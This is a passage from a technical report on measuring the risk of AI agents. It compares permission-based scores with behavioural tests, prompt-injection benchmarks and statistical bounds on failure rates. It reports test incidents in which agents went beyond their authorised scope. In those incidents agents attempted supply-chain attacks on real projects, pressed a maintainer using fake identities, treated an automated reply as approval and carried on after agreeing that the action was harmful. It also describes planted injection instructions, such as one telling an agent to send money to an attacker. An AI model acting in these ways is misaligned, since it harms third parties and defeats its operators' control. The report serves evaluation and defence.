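Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that no single number can represent an agent's risk. A bank can hold reserves against losses because both are measured in money. An agent may lose money, expose customer records and break regulations in the same session, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit. The controls are not interchangeable either, since extra review capacity cannot recall leaked data. They propose describing risk as the set of control settings under which an organisation would accept the agent. In their simulation, when review fell below a certain level, no amount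 of reversibility made the agent acceptable, because nobody could undo its worst actions. A single score would let strong performance on one control offset that failure.

### AgentRiskBOM

Software companies often keep a bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the idea to what an agent is allowed to do. The record lists the agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval steps, logs, and links to other agents. A program calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory, and weak governance, such as missing approvals.

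The researchers filled in records for 13 open-source agents, whose mean score was 53.5. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, scored highest at 71.0 and was the only one in the High band. None reached the Critical band. But seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with powerful tools, which the researchers consider a priority for review. A team that looked only for High scores would have missed at least six of these seven.

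To see how much the result depended on the formula, Dutta and Moharir scored the agents again with different weights and a system of penalties. The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two methods (1 means identical order), but only 6 of the 13 agents (46%) received the same label, such as Moderate or High, from both. Basing approval on a label is therefore risky, and the researchers recommend the score only for setting priorities and noticing changes.

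The record may be more useful than the score. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or turning off logging. A program that compared the old and new versions identified every change and its type. Each change altered a field that the program was built to compare, so the result shows that the comparison works but doesn't show whether it would find weaknesses nobody recorded. They also found that the record revealed all the categories of risk they had modelled, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials. They had designed the record to contain fields for those risks, so this result mainly shows what the older format leaves out.

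The score depends on accurate entries. The PocketOS founder, for example, would have recorded the token as managing only web domains, so the score would have been too low. Attempting calls that should be forbidden could reveal such a mistake before the score is calculated.

### One score or a profile

A single score helps a team with hundreds of agents decide which to review first, and it makes assessors ask the same questions about each one. OWASP suggests that a committee use AIVSS results, along with its own judgement, to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The classification then determines how much testing the agent needs before release. A profile of separate numbers can rank two agents only if one is worse on every measure or somebody decides which measures matter most.

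A single combined score doesn't show what needs repair in an agent. Consider two more hypothetical agents, one that updates a warehouse's stock records and one that writes to customers. Each has a flaw with a CVSS base of 6.0 and a factor sum of 5.0, so with AIVSS's default values both score 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9. The stock agent's factor points come mainly from its powerful tools and changing roles, while the customer agent's come mainly from its memory and untraceable decisions.

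| Measure | Stock agent | Letter-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that carry untrusted text | 1 | 6 |
| Write tools unused in 90 days | 75% | 0% |
| Records it could alter or disclose before containment | 200,000 | 900 |
| Irreversible share of its external actions | 2% | 90% |
| Containment time | 10 minutes | 6 hours |

The stock agent and the letter-writing agent both score 7.9 but need different fixes, though someone who saw only the scores might give them the same one. The stock agent needs fewer write tools and a limit on the records each write can change. Those changes would do little for the letter-writing agent, which uses all its tools and reaches few records. It needs a delay or an approval step before letters go out, and a much faster way to notice trouble and shut the agent down.

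An organisation can use the score to decide which agents to review first and the profile to decide what to change. For approval, it can set a separate limit on each measure. The shop might require containment within 15 minutes and at least one backup the agent cannot delete, whatever the agent's overall score. People still have to choose these limits, but they don't have to decide how many minutes of containment time a backup offsets.

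## Where configuration fails to predict learned behaviour

No approval limit the shop might set would show that it had switched to a worse model. Suppose it tries two models with the same 20 tools, credentials and rate limits. One causes a harmful episode in 0.1% of tasks and the other in 0.5%, which means 2 and 10 episodes a month over 2,000 tasks. Either agent could alter at most 45,000 records before containment, but the shop's expected harm would rise from about $30,000 a month at the lower rate to about $151,000 at the higher one.

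The gap is easier to locate in a formula:

expected harm per task = Σ P(a) × H(a), summed over every permitted course of action a

Expected harm is the sum of P(a) × H(a) over the actions open to the agent, where P(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and H(a) is the harm that follows. Configuration determines which actions appear in the sum, and backups and rate limits reduce H. Training largely determines P, along with the wording of the task and whatever the agent reads while working. A control that reliably blocks an action sets its probability to zero for every model, but configuration does not fix the probability of an action it permits.

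### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Some researchers have held the permissions fixed and changed only the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied over-privileged tool selection, in which an agent uses a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might use a tool that opens a whole workspace, including emails and files, even though it also has one that only reads calendars.

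Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as databases and healthcare. In each, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a stronger tool would be reasonable if the weaker ones could not do the job. The agent has five turns, and the lower-privilege tools can return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that have nothing to do with permissions. The main measure is

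over-privileged use rate = scenarios with a higher-privilege call while a lower-privilege tool remained untried ÷ all scenarios

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, reached 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. All eleven had the same tools for the same tasks, so measuring their permission gaps would have shown no difference between them.

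Tool errors caused most of the premature use of stronger tools in some models. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so as its first choice in only 5, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked would have missed about nine-tenths of these cases.

The rate also varied with the kind of extra power the stronger tools gave. Qwen3.5-397B chose too strong a tool in 45.7% of scenarios where the stronger tools bypassed a safety check, but in 13.1% of those where they affected more users or systems than necessary. A count of high-privilege tools would not show this difference.

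The rate measures how often an agent uses a tool with more authority than the task needs, which means a mistake or a planted instruction could do more damage. Using a stronger tool is not harmful in itself, and in these simulations it completed the task.

### Staying within a skill's written limits

Many agents also use skills, which are written guides that describe the scope, usual steps and relevant tools for a type of task. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether models pick a suitably narrow skill and then stay within it. Its 60 skills and 174 tools cover email, online shopping and file management, and each skill and tool has a privilege level from 0 (only observing) to 4 (bulk or administrative control). The models saw ordinary descriptions but not the privilege levels, and they were not told to prefer less privilege when selecting a skill.

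In 600 requests, the model had to choose one of 20 skills. In another 1,543, it received a skill's full text and every tool in that field, and had to list the tools it would use. A response failed if it exceeded the least privilege required or contained no usable choice. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Skill choice failed | Tool choice failed | Excess tools | No usable choice |
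|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.4% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 62.5% | 47.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 66.6% | 43.8% | 22.8% |

Of the ten models, GPT-5.4 failed most often at choosing tools but had the lowest rate of excess tools, because nearly a quarter of its responses contained no usable choice. Which model looks safest therefore depends on whether the analyst counts an agent that does nothing as a failure.

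The failure rate rose to 92%, even without an attacker, when ordinary wording made a broader tool look quicker or simpler than a series of narrow ones.

Strict marking probably explains part of these high rates. In the tool test, Li and colleagues counted any tool outside the reference set as excess, even if it had no more privilege than the reference tools. A model could therefore lose marks for a different but equally narrow choice, as on AuthBench. Li and colleagues also report that only 6.4–14.3% of requests would succeed at both stages. These figures match the product of each model's exact-match rates for the two tests (54.8% × 26.1% = 14.3% for Claude Opus 4.7), a calculation that is valid only if success at one stage doesn't affect success at the other. The models named tools but never called them.

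### Telling the agent how powerful each tool is

If agents choose overly powerful tools because they cannot tell which ones those are, labels showing each tool's privilege should help. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios, in 27,456 runs. In one scenario, the agent's task is to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and logs, and three bypass that system, for example by writing directly to the database.

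One condition added a label to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Another instead instructed the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same privilege level. A third combined the two. The first call to each lower-privilege tool always failed, and a second call to the same tool always worked.

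| Model | Early use, no signal | Early use, labels | Early use, instruction | Early use, both | Finished safely, no signal → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% → 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
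| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

"Early use" means calling a higher-privilege tool before trying all three weaker ones, and "finished safely" means completing the task without any higher-privilege tool.

Labels reduced early use of stronger tools in every model that often used them early, but in most cases they only delayed the switch. Qwen3.5-397B's early use fell by 19.3 percentage points, while its use of stronger tools after all three weaker ones had failed once rose by 15.1 points. In one scenario, the agent was asked to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked. Across all scenarios, the model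 still used a stronger tool 39.3% of the time when given both.

An agent can also have a low rate of early use because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so without any signal it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. An operator might prefer that to an unnecessary database override, but the agent would get little work done.

To check that the labels worked because of their content, Parkinson and colleagues also tried notes of the same length that gave each tool's typical response time. These notes did not reduce early use in any model, and in DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it from 18.6% to 30.7%. A harmless note about speed therefore changed how often an agent used excess privilege, even though its permissions stayed the same.

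The model reads the labels as text, so anyone who can tamper with a tool's description can also tamper with its label. The researchers recommend taking labels from a trusted source and keeping enforcement outside the model.

### Actions outside the scope of a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has recorded agents going much further than choosing an overly powerful tool. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The public does not get the models in this form.

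In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
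|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts amount to 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI's errors in some task prompts also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. These errors do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also left the scope in some runs where they had what they needed.

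The agents used internet access that AISI had granted, and none broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. According to OpenAI, AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The agents could therefore reach the whole internet, and no control prevented attacks outside the simulated networks. The activity began on July 25. The first alert came on July 28, and AISI ended all runs within an hour of it.

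AISI later tested for the same behaviour in an environment simulated entirely by language models, so no action reached a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes this test of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The cyber classifiers were again off. The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people depend on.

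Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when revised instructions limited the scope to a list of local systems. It often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

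According to AISI, the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. It says Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, where OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it. The percentages therefore describe what the models attempted with a safeguard removed, not how often attacks would succeed against a deployed product.

### A new model under old settings

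Under the conditions of AISI's simulation, an operator that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra and kept all permissions the same would have seen the rate of completed attacks rise 4.6-fold. The system's AIVSS score would barely have changed.

Anthropic isolated the effect of the model more closely by replaying the July incident. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from one point in its transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays under similar conditions. The 83% applies only from that point, in a run that was already going wrong, so it is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in ordinary tasks. The comparison may also make the other models look safer than they are, because they were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had produced. On their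 own, they might not have reached that point, or might have reached a different one that was just as dangerous.

Developers sometimes catch a bad update before customers receive it. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and its head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within scope and authorisation (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). An organisation that buys access to a model cannot detect such a problem from its own permission settings. At a minimum, it should record the exact model version beside the agent's permissions and treat a new version as a change in posture, even if the provider describes it as a routine improvement.

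### Permitted actions that do harm together

An analyst can review 20 tools one at a time, but harm may depend on the order in which an agent uses them. A 12-step task with 20 tools allows 20¹² (about 4 quadrillion) sequences of tool calls, too many to review, even before counting different arguments. Rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message, cover only the combinations that somebody has thought of.

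Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to read customer records and edit product descriptions. Both permissions are ordinary for an agent that maintains a shop's database. If the agent copied a customer's complaint into a product description, along with the customer's name and address, it would publish those details on the shop's website. A rule against external messages would not prevent this, because the agent would only be writing to the shop's database.

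Most of the steps in AISI's live incident also look harmless alone. Developers open accounts, post comments and propose changes to public projects every day, but here the purpose of the sequence made it an attack. Configuration can show that such a sequence is possible, but whether the model tends to put the steps together can only be learned from a record of the agent's behaviour.

### Routes missing from the inventory

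Permission inventories list only the routes that people know about. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network used to test whether models can find unknown routes. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and its builders had not planted any attack routes. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

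Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network was the same each time, so an agent's reach depended on what its model could find. A graph of that reach based on known credentials and permissions would have been equally incomplete for all three models, but the missing paths would have mattered only for the two that could exploit them.

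A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models more initial access to internal systems, although they still had no login credentials. The results therefore do not show whether the models could have broken in from outside. The error also illustrates the problem being studied, since AISI's own description of the starting permissions was wrong.

Effective authority is supposed to come from the configuration, but a more capable model may extend it by finding a flaw or a forgotten credential. This weakens the distinction between measures of configuration and measures of learned behaviour. A damage bound that held for last year's model can be too low for this year's, even if no one has changed the network.

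### Behaviour that depends on the situation

One behavioural test is not enough to predict how a model will behave, because its rate of harmful or out-of-scope actions varies with its circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol has at least four published rates. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports one from AISI's regular cyber evaluations, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another from OpenAI.

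| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal | 12.6% |
| AISI's runs with live internet | At least one unsanctioned live action | 3% |
| AISI's simulation | Completing a supply-chain attack outside the scope | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's own evaluation | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |

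The definitions differ, so the rates need not agree. Changing the test can also reverse a comparison between models. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the authorised target, and OpenAI describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol. Both findings can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and not in another. An operator whose tasks resemble neither test has little basis in this evidence for choosing between the models.

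Smaller differences in test setup can also affect the measured rates. Yang and colleagues measured an over-privileged use rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios, with the tools in a different order and the model running on a different system. Parkinson and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with and without the temporary errors. The model used a stronger tool too early in 56.6% of scenarios with the errors, but used one at all in only 8.1% without them.

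Extra information does not reliably improve behaviour. AISI repeatedly edited the progress summary given to Mythos 5 to state that its target was a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked whether proceeding would be harmful, the model often agreed that it would but proceeded anyway. An agent's answers about what it would do are therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

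### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Security engineers can make a strong case that operators don't need to know how often an agent attempts an action if a control always blocks it. For example, a database that rejects any write affecting more than 100 records does so for every model, in every situation and after every update. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on whether a model tests its boundaries.

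The reply works if enforcement is complete, meaning that every route to a harmful effect passes through a control the agent cannot alter, including routes through other credentials, other agents and faulty software. Zero Energy shows how hard this is to confirm for a whole network. It is much easier to confirm for an agent with one narrow connection to one database. Even complete enforcement may not last. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to monitor.

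The damage that remains possible must also be small. The shop's present limits allow a loss of 45,000 records in one episode, or $90,000 at $2 a record before recovery. Limits of 5 writes a minute and 10 records per write would reduce this to 750 records (5 × 10 × 15 minutes), or $1,500.

| Limits in the invented shop | Largest loss per episode | Two episodes a month | Ten episodes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
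| Present | $90,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| 5 writes a minute, 10 records per write | $1,500 | $3,000 | $15,000 |

Choosing the worse model could cost the shop up to $720,000 more a month under the present limits, but at most $12,000 more under the tighter ones. Tighter limits therefore reduce how much the shop can gain by testing the model's behaviour, and if they are tight enough, a test would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

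But "whatever the model does" includes going wrong in every task. With 2,000 tasks a month, a limit of $1,500 per episode would still permit a monthly loss of $3 million. To bound the monthly loss, the shop would also need a cumulative limit across tasks, or a rule that suspends the agent after the first harmful episode until someone has found the cause. A suspension rule helps only if the shop notices the episode.

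### When useful work requires dangerous permissions

Tight limits can prevent the agent from doing its job. Suppose the shop holds a sale and has to change 40,000 prices. At the present maximum of 3,000 records a minute, the agent needs about 13 minutes. At 50 records a minute under the tighter limits, it would need more than 13 hours. The shop could lift the limits for the sale, but the agent would then have its full destructive capacity while they were off.

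A correct external policy would have removed the stronger tools in every ToolPrivBench scenario, because no task needed them. But the tools each task required were known when the benchmark was built, whereas a working system has to infer them from the user's request. The models that wrote Zhu and Wang's certificates identified the exact resources a task needed in only 18–58% of cases. If the resulting policy permits too many tools, the model can still choose the wrong one.

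An external check can replace trust in the model mainly when someone can specify the correct result beforehand. For the sale, the shop's staff could approve a price list, and the database could accept only changes that match it. The agent could then work at full speed, and a different model could not set a wrong price unless the list contained one.

Many of the tasks that make an agent worth using have no list of right answers to check its actions against. If a shop asks its agent to merge duplicate customer records, software outside the model can limit the number of merges and keep the originals. It cannot check whether every merge is right, because working out which records belong to the same person is the agent's job. With the same permissions and limits, one model might wrongly combine two customers who share a name and address in one merge out of a thousand, and another in one out of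 fifty. The shop can measure its agent's error rate only by testing it on records whose owners are already known.

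## Testing behaviour and reading the results

A test on customer records with known owners would measure only one kind of mistake. To estimate how often the invented shop's agent does anything it shouldn't, testers have to run it through many scenarios, some ordinary and some containing an attack, and count the violations in its logs.

### Unsafe and out-of-role actions

Dehghantanha defines two rates for this purpose:

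unsafe action rate = scenarios with a policy violation ÷ all scenarios

out-of-role action rate = executed actions outside the agent's role ÷ all executed actions

The role is a written contract that lists the actions and arguments the agent may use, and it can be narrower than the agent's effective authority. Suppose the shop's agent executes 6,000 actions in 400 scenarios. A program compares each logged call with the contract and finds 30 outside it, such as a call that changes an employee's access rights, so the out-of-role action rate is 30 ÷ 6,000 = 0.5%. Other programs compare the database before and after each run and search the network records for data sent outside the company. They find violations in 12 scenarios, so the unsafe action rate is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%.

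Neither the unsafe action rate nor the out-of-role rate can replace the other. An agent that publishes a customer's address in a product description violates policy using calls the contract allows, so this raises only the unsafe action rate. An agent that made 6,000 extra harmless lookups would halve its out-of-role rate without behaving any better. The out-of-role rate also omits calls that a control blocked, which testers should count separately because they show what the agent would have done if the control had failed.

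A different set of 400 scenarios would give slightly different rates. Dehghantanha recommends using the bootstrap to estimate how much they might vary. A program draws 400 scenarios at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For the shop's unsafe action rate, the interval is about 1.5% to 4.8%.

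For the out-of-role rate, the program should draw whole scenarios, because the actions within one run influence each other. If 25 of the 30 out-of-role actions came from a single run, drawing individual actions would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 0.3% to 0.7%. Drawing scenarios would widen the interval to between almost zero and about 1.4%, since more than a third of the draws would miss that run.

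### Four public benchmarks

Most published rates come from shared benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a team's Slack messages, a travel agency and a bank. In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the data contains a planted instruction to send as much money as possible to an attacker. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers ten roles, such as system administrator, and adds tools to the agent's list that serve only the attacker.

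*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* (DTap; Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replicates more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal.

| Benchmark | Attack cases | Where the attacks come from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
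| AgentDojo | 629 at launch | A standard text, or attacks that testers add | The simulated environment shows the attacker's goal was met |
| ASB | 400 attack tasks | Several standard wordings, poisoned memory and backdoors | The agent uses the attacker's tools |
| AgentDyn | 560 | AgentDojo's standard text | The agent achieves the attacker's goal |
| DTap | 3,876 | An automated attacker that refines its attempts | The simulated environment shows the attacker's goal was met |

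These differences make the rates hard to compare. ASB would count a call to the attacker's tool even if it accomplished nothing, whereas AgentDojo would require a result, such as a completed transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues check the environment with ordinary code because text that misleads the agent might also mislead a language model acting as judge. Reading the agent's final answer would also be unreliable, since Chen and colleagues found that agents built on two frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it.

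The choice of attacks affects the results at least as much. In ASB, average attack success across 13 models ranged from 7.9% for poisoned memory to 84.3% for a mixture of attacks. For DTap, Chen and colleagues kept attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent, for example one running GPT-5.1. The attack success rates for planted instructions, from 17.7% to 55.7%, therefore come from attacks already known to work, and this selection may put models that resemble the stand-in at a disadvantage.

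The software around the model also affects the result. On DTap's planted instructions, GPT-5.2 had an attack success rate of 46.7% in OpenAI's agent framework and 35.6% in OpenClaw. The same model can also look much safer on one benchmark than on another. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

### Counting useful work as well

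Some defences achieve a low attack success rate by preventing most useful work, as Li and colleagues' AgentDyn results for GPT-4o show:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
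| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything else. This stops planted text from changing the plan, but it also stops the agent from adapting to what it finds, which it must do in every AgentDyn task. PromptGuard2 shows why testers need completion rates both with and without attacks. It discards a tool's entire output when it detects an injection, so it interfered little with normal work but made the agent much less useful under attack.

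Small differences in the first column mean little. It covers only 60 tasks, so each figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Du and colleagues point out that the attack success rate and the completion rate under attack therefore need not add up to 100%. The most useful single figure for an operator would be the share of attacked runs in which the agent finished the user's task and did nothing for the attacker.

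ASB's combined score multiplies the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks resisted. An agent that completes every task but resists only half of the attacks scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that resists every attack but completes only half of its tasks gets the same score, although these are very different results for an agent with access to payments.

An agent can also seem to resist an attack because it isn't capable of carrying it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this in AgentDojo. Testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails at that request, its failure under attack is not evidence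 of security.

### What a clean test rules out

The bootstrap fails when a test finds no violations. Every sample drawn from 300 clean runs is also clean, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%. A better method is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. At 2,000 similar tasks a month, a 1% rate would mean about 20 harmful episodes. The shop's expected-harm calculation assumed a rate of one in a thousand, so a 1% rate would raise its monthly figure from about $30,000 to about $300,000.

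The true rate may be far below the bound, but showing that takes many more runs. The shop would need about 6,000 clean runs to support a claim of at most one episode in a month of 2,000 tasks. A single failure in the original 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 32 episodes a month.

The bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, so if all 300 runs contained an attack, it covers only attacked tasks. If attackers reached one task in 50, the shop's agent would face 40 attacked tasks a month, and a rate of 1% would mean 0.4 successful attacks a month. This calculation excludes ordinary mistakes, which need their own test.

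Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Running 30 tasks ten times each produces 300 results, but an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. If repeated runs always agreed, there would be 30 effective trials and a bound of 9.5%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because all the results are the same, so the cautious choice is to count distinct tasks.

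Benchmarks also reuse tasks and attacker goals across cases. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDyn's 560 cases pair 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals. If no attack succeeded in any of the 560 cases, that would suggest an upper bound of 0.5% on the attack success rate. But if an agent's resistance depended mostly on the attacker's goal, the test would contain only 28 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

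### When the attacker can try again

Most attackers can make more than one attempt. The formula for several independent agents applies here too, with p as the chance that one attempt succeeds and k as the number of attempts:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A customer of the invented shop could make those attempts by placing 100 small orders, each with a different delivery note. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% rate against an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques, and calls this a meaningful risk.

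Real attempts are rarely independent, as results for several Claude models show. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The fourth column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
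|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks never succeed on half of an agent's tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half, the average is still 1% per attempt. Within 100 attempts, 87% of the vulnerable tasks would fail at least once, but only 43% of all tasks would, compared with 63% if every task had the same 1% rate. Testers should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average.

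Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on the first, so the formula would give too low a figure.

### Injection results in system cards

A system card is a developer's report of a model's test results. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection along with malicious uses of coding and computer-use agents. According to TechFeed, the main injection benchmark covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after Claude models had come close to the maximum score on an older benchmark.

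Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 28 scenarios, the gap between the two Claude models is too small to mean much, but the gap between them and the others is large. The results warrant caution because Anthropic helped design the benchmark and its own models came first.

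Gray Swan has since started a tracker that it funds and controls itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. An operator choosing a model should compare the tracker's figures only with each other, not with those in the Opus 5 card, because the test cases may differ.

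Anthropic's cards also show how much depends on safeguards outside the model's own training. VentureBeat reports these attack success rates for two earlier models:

| Model and setting | How Anthropic counted | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

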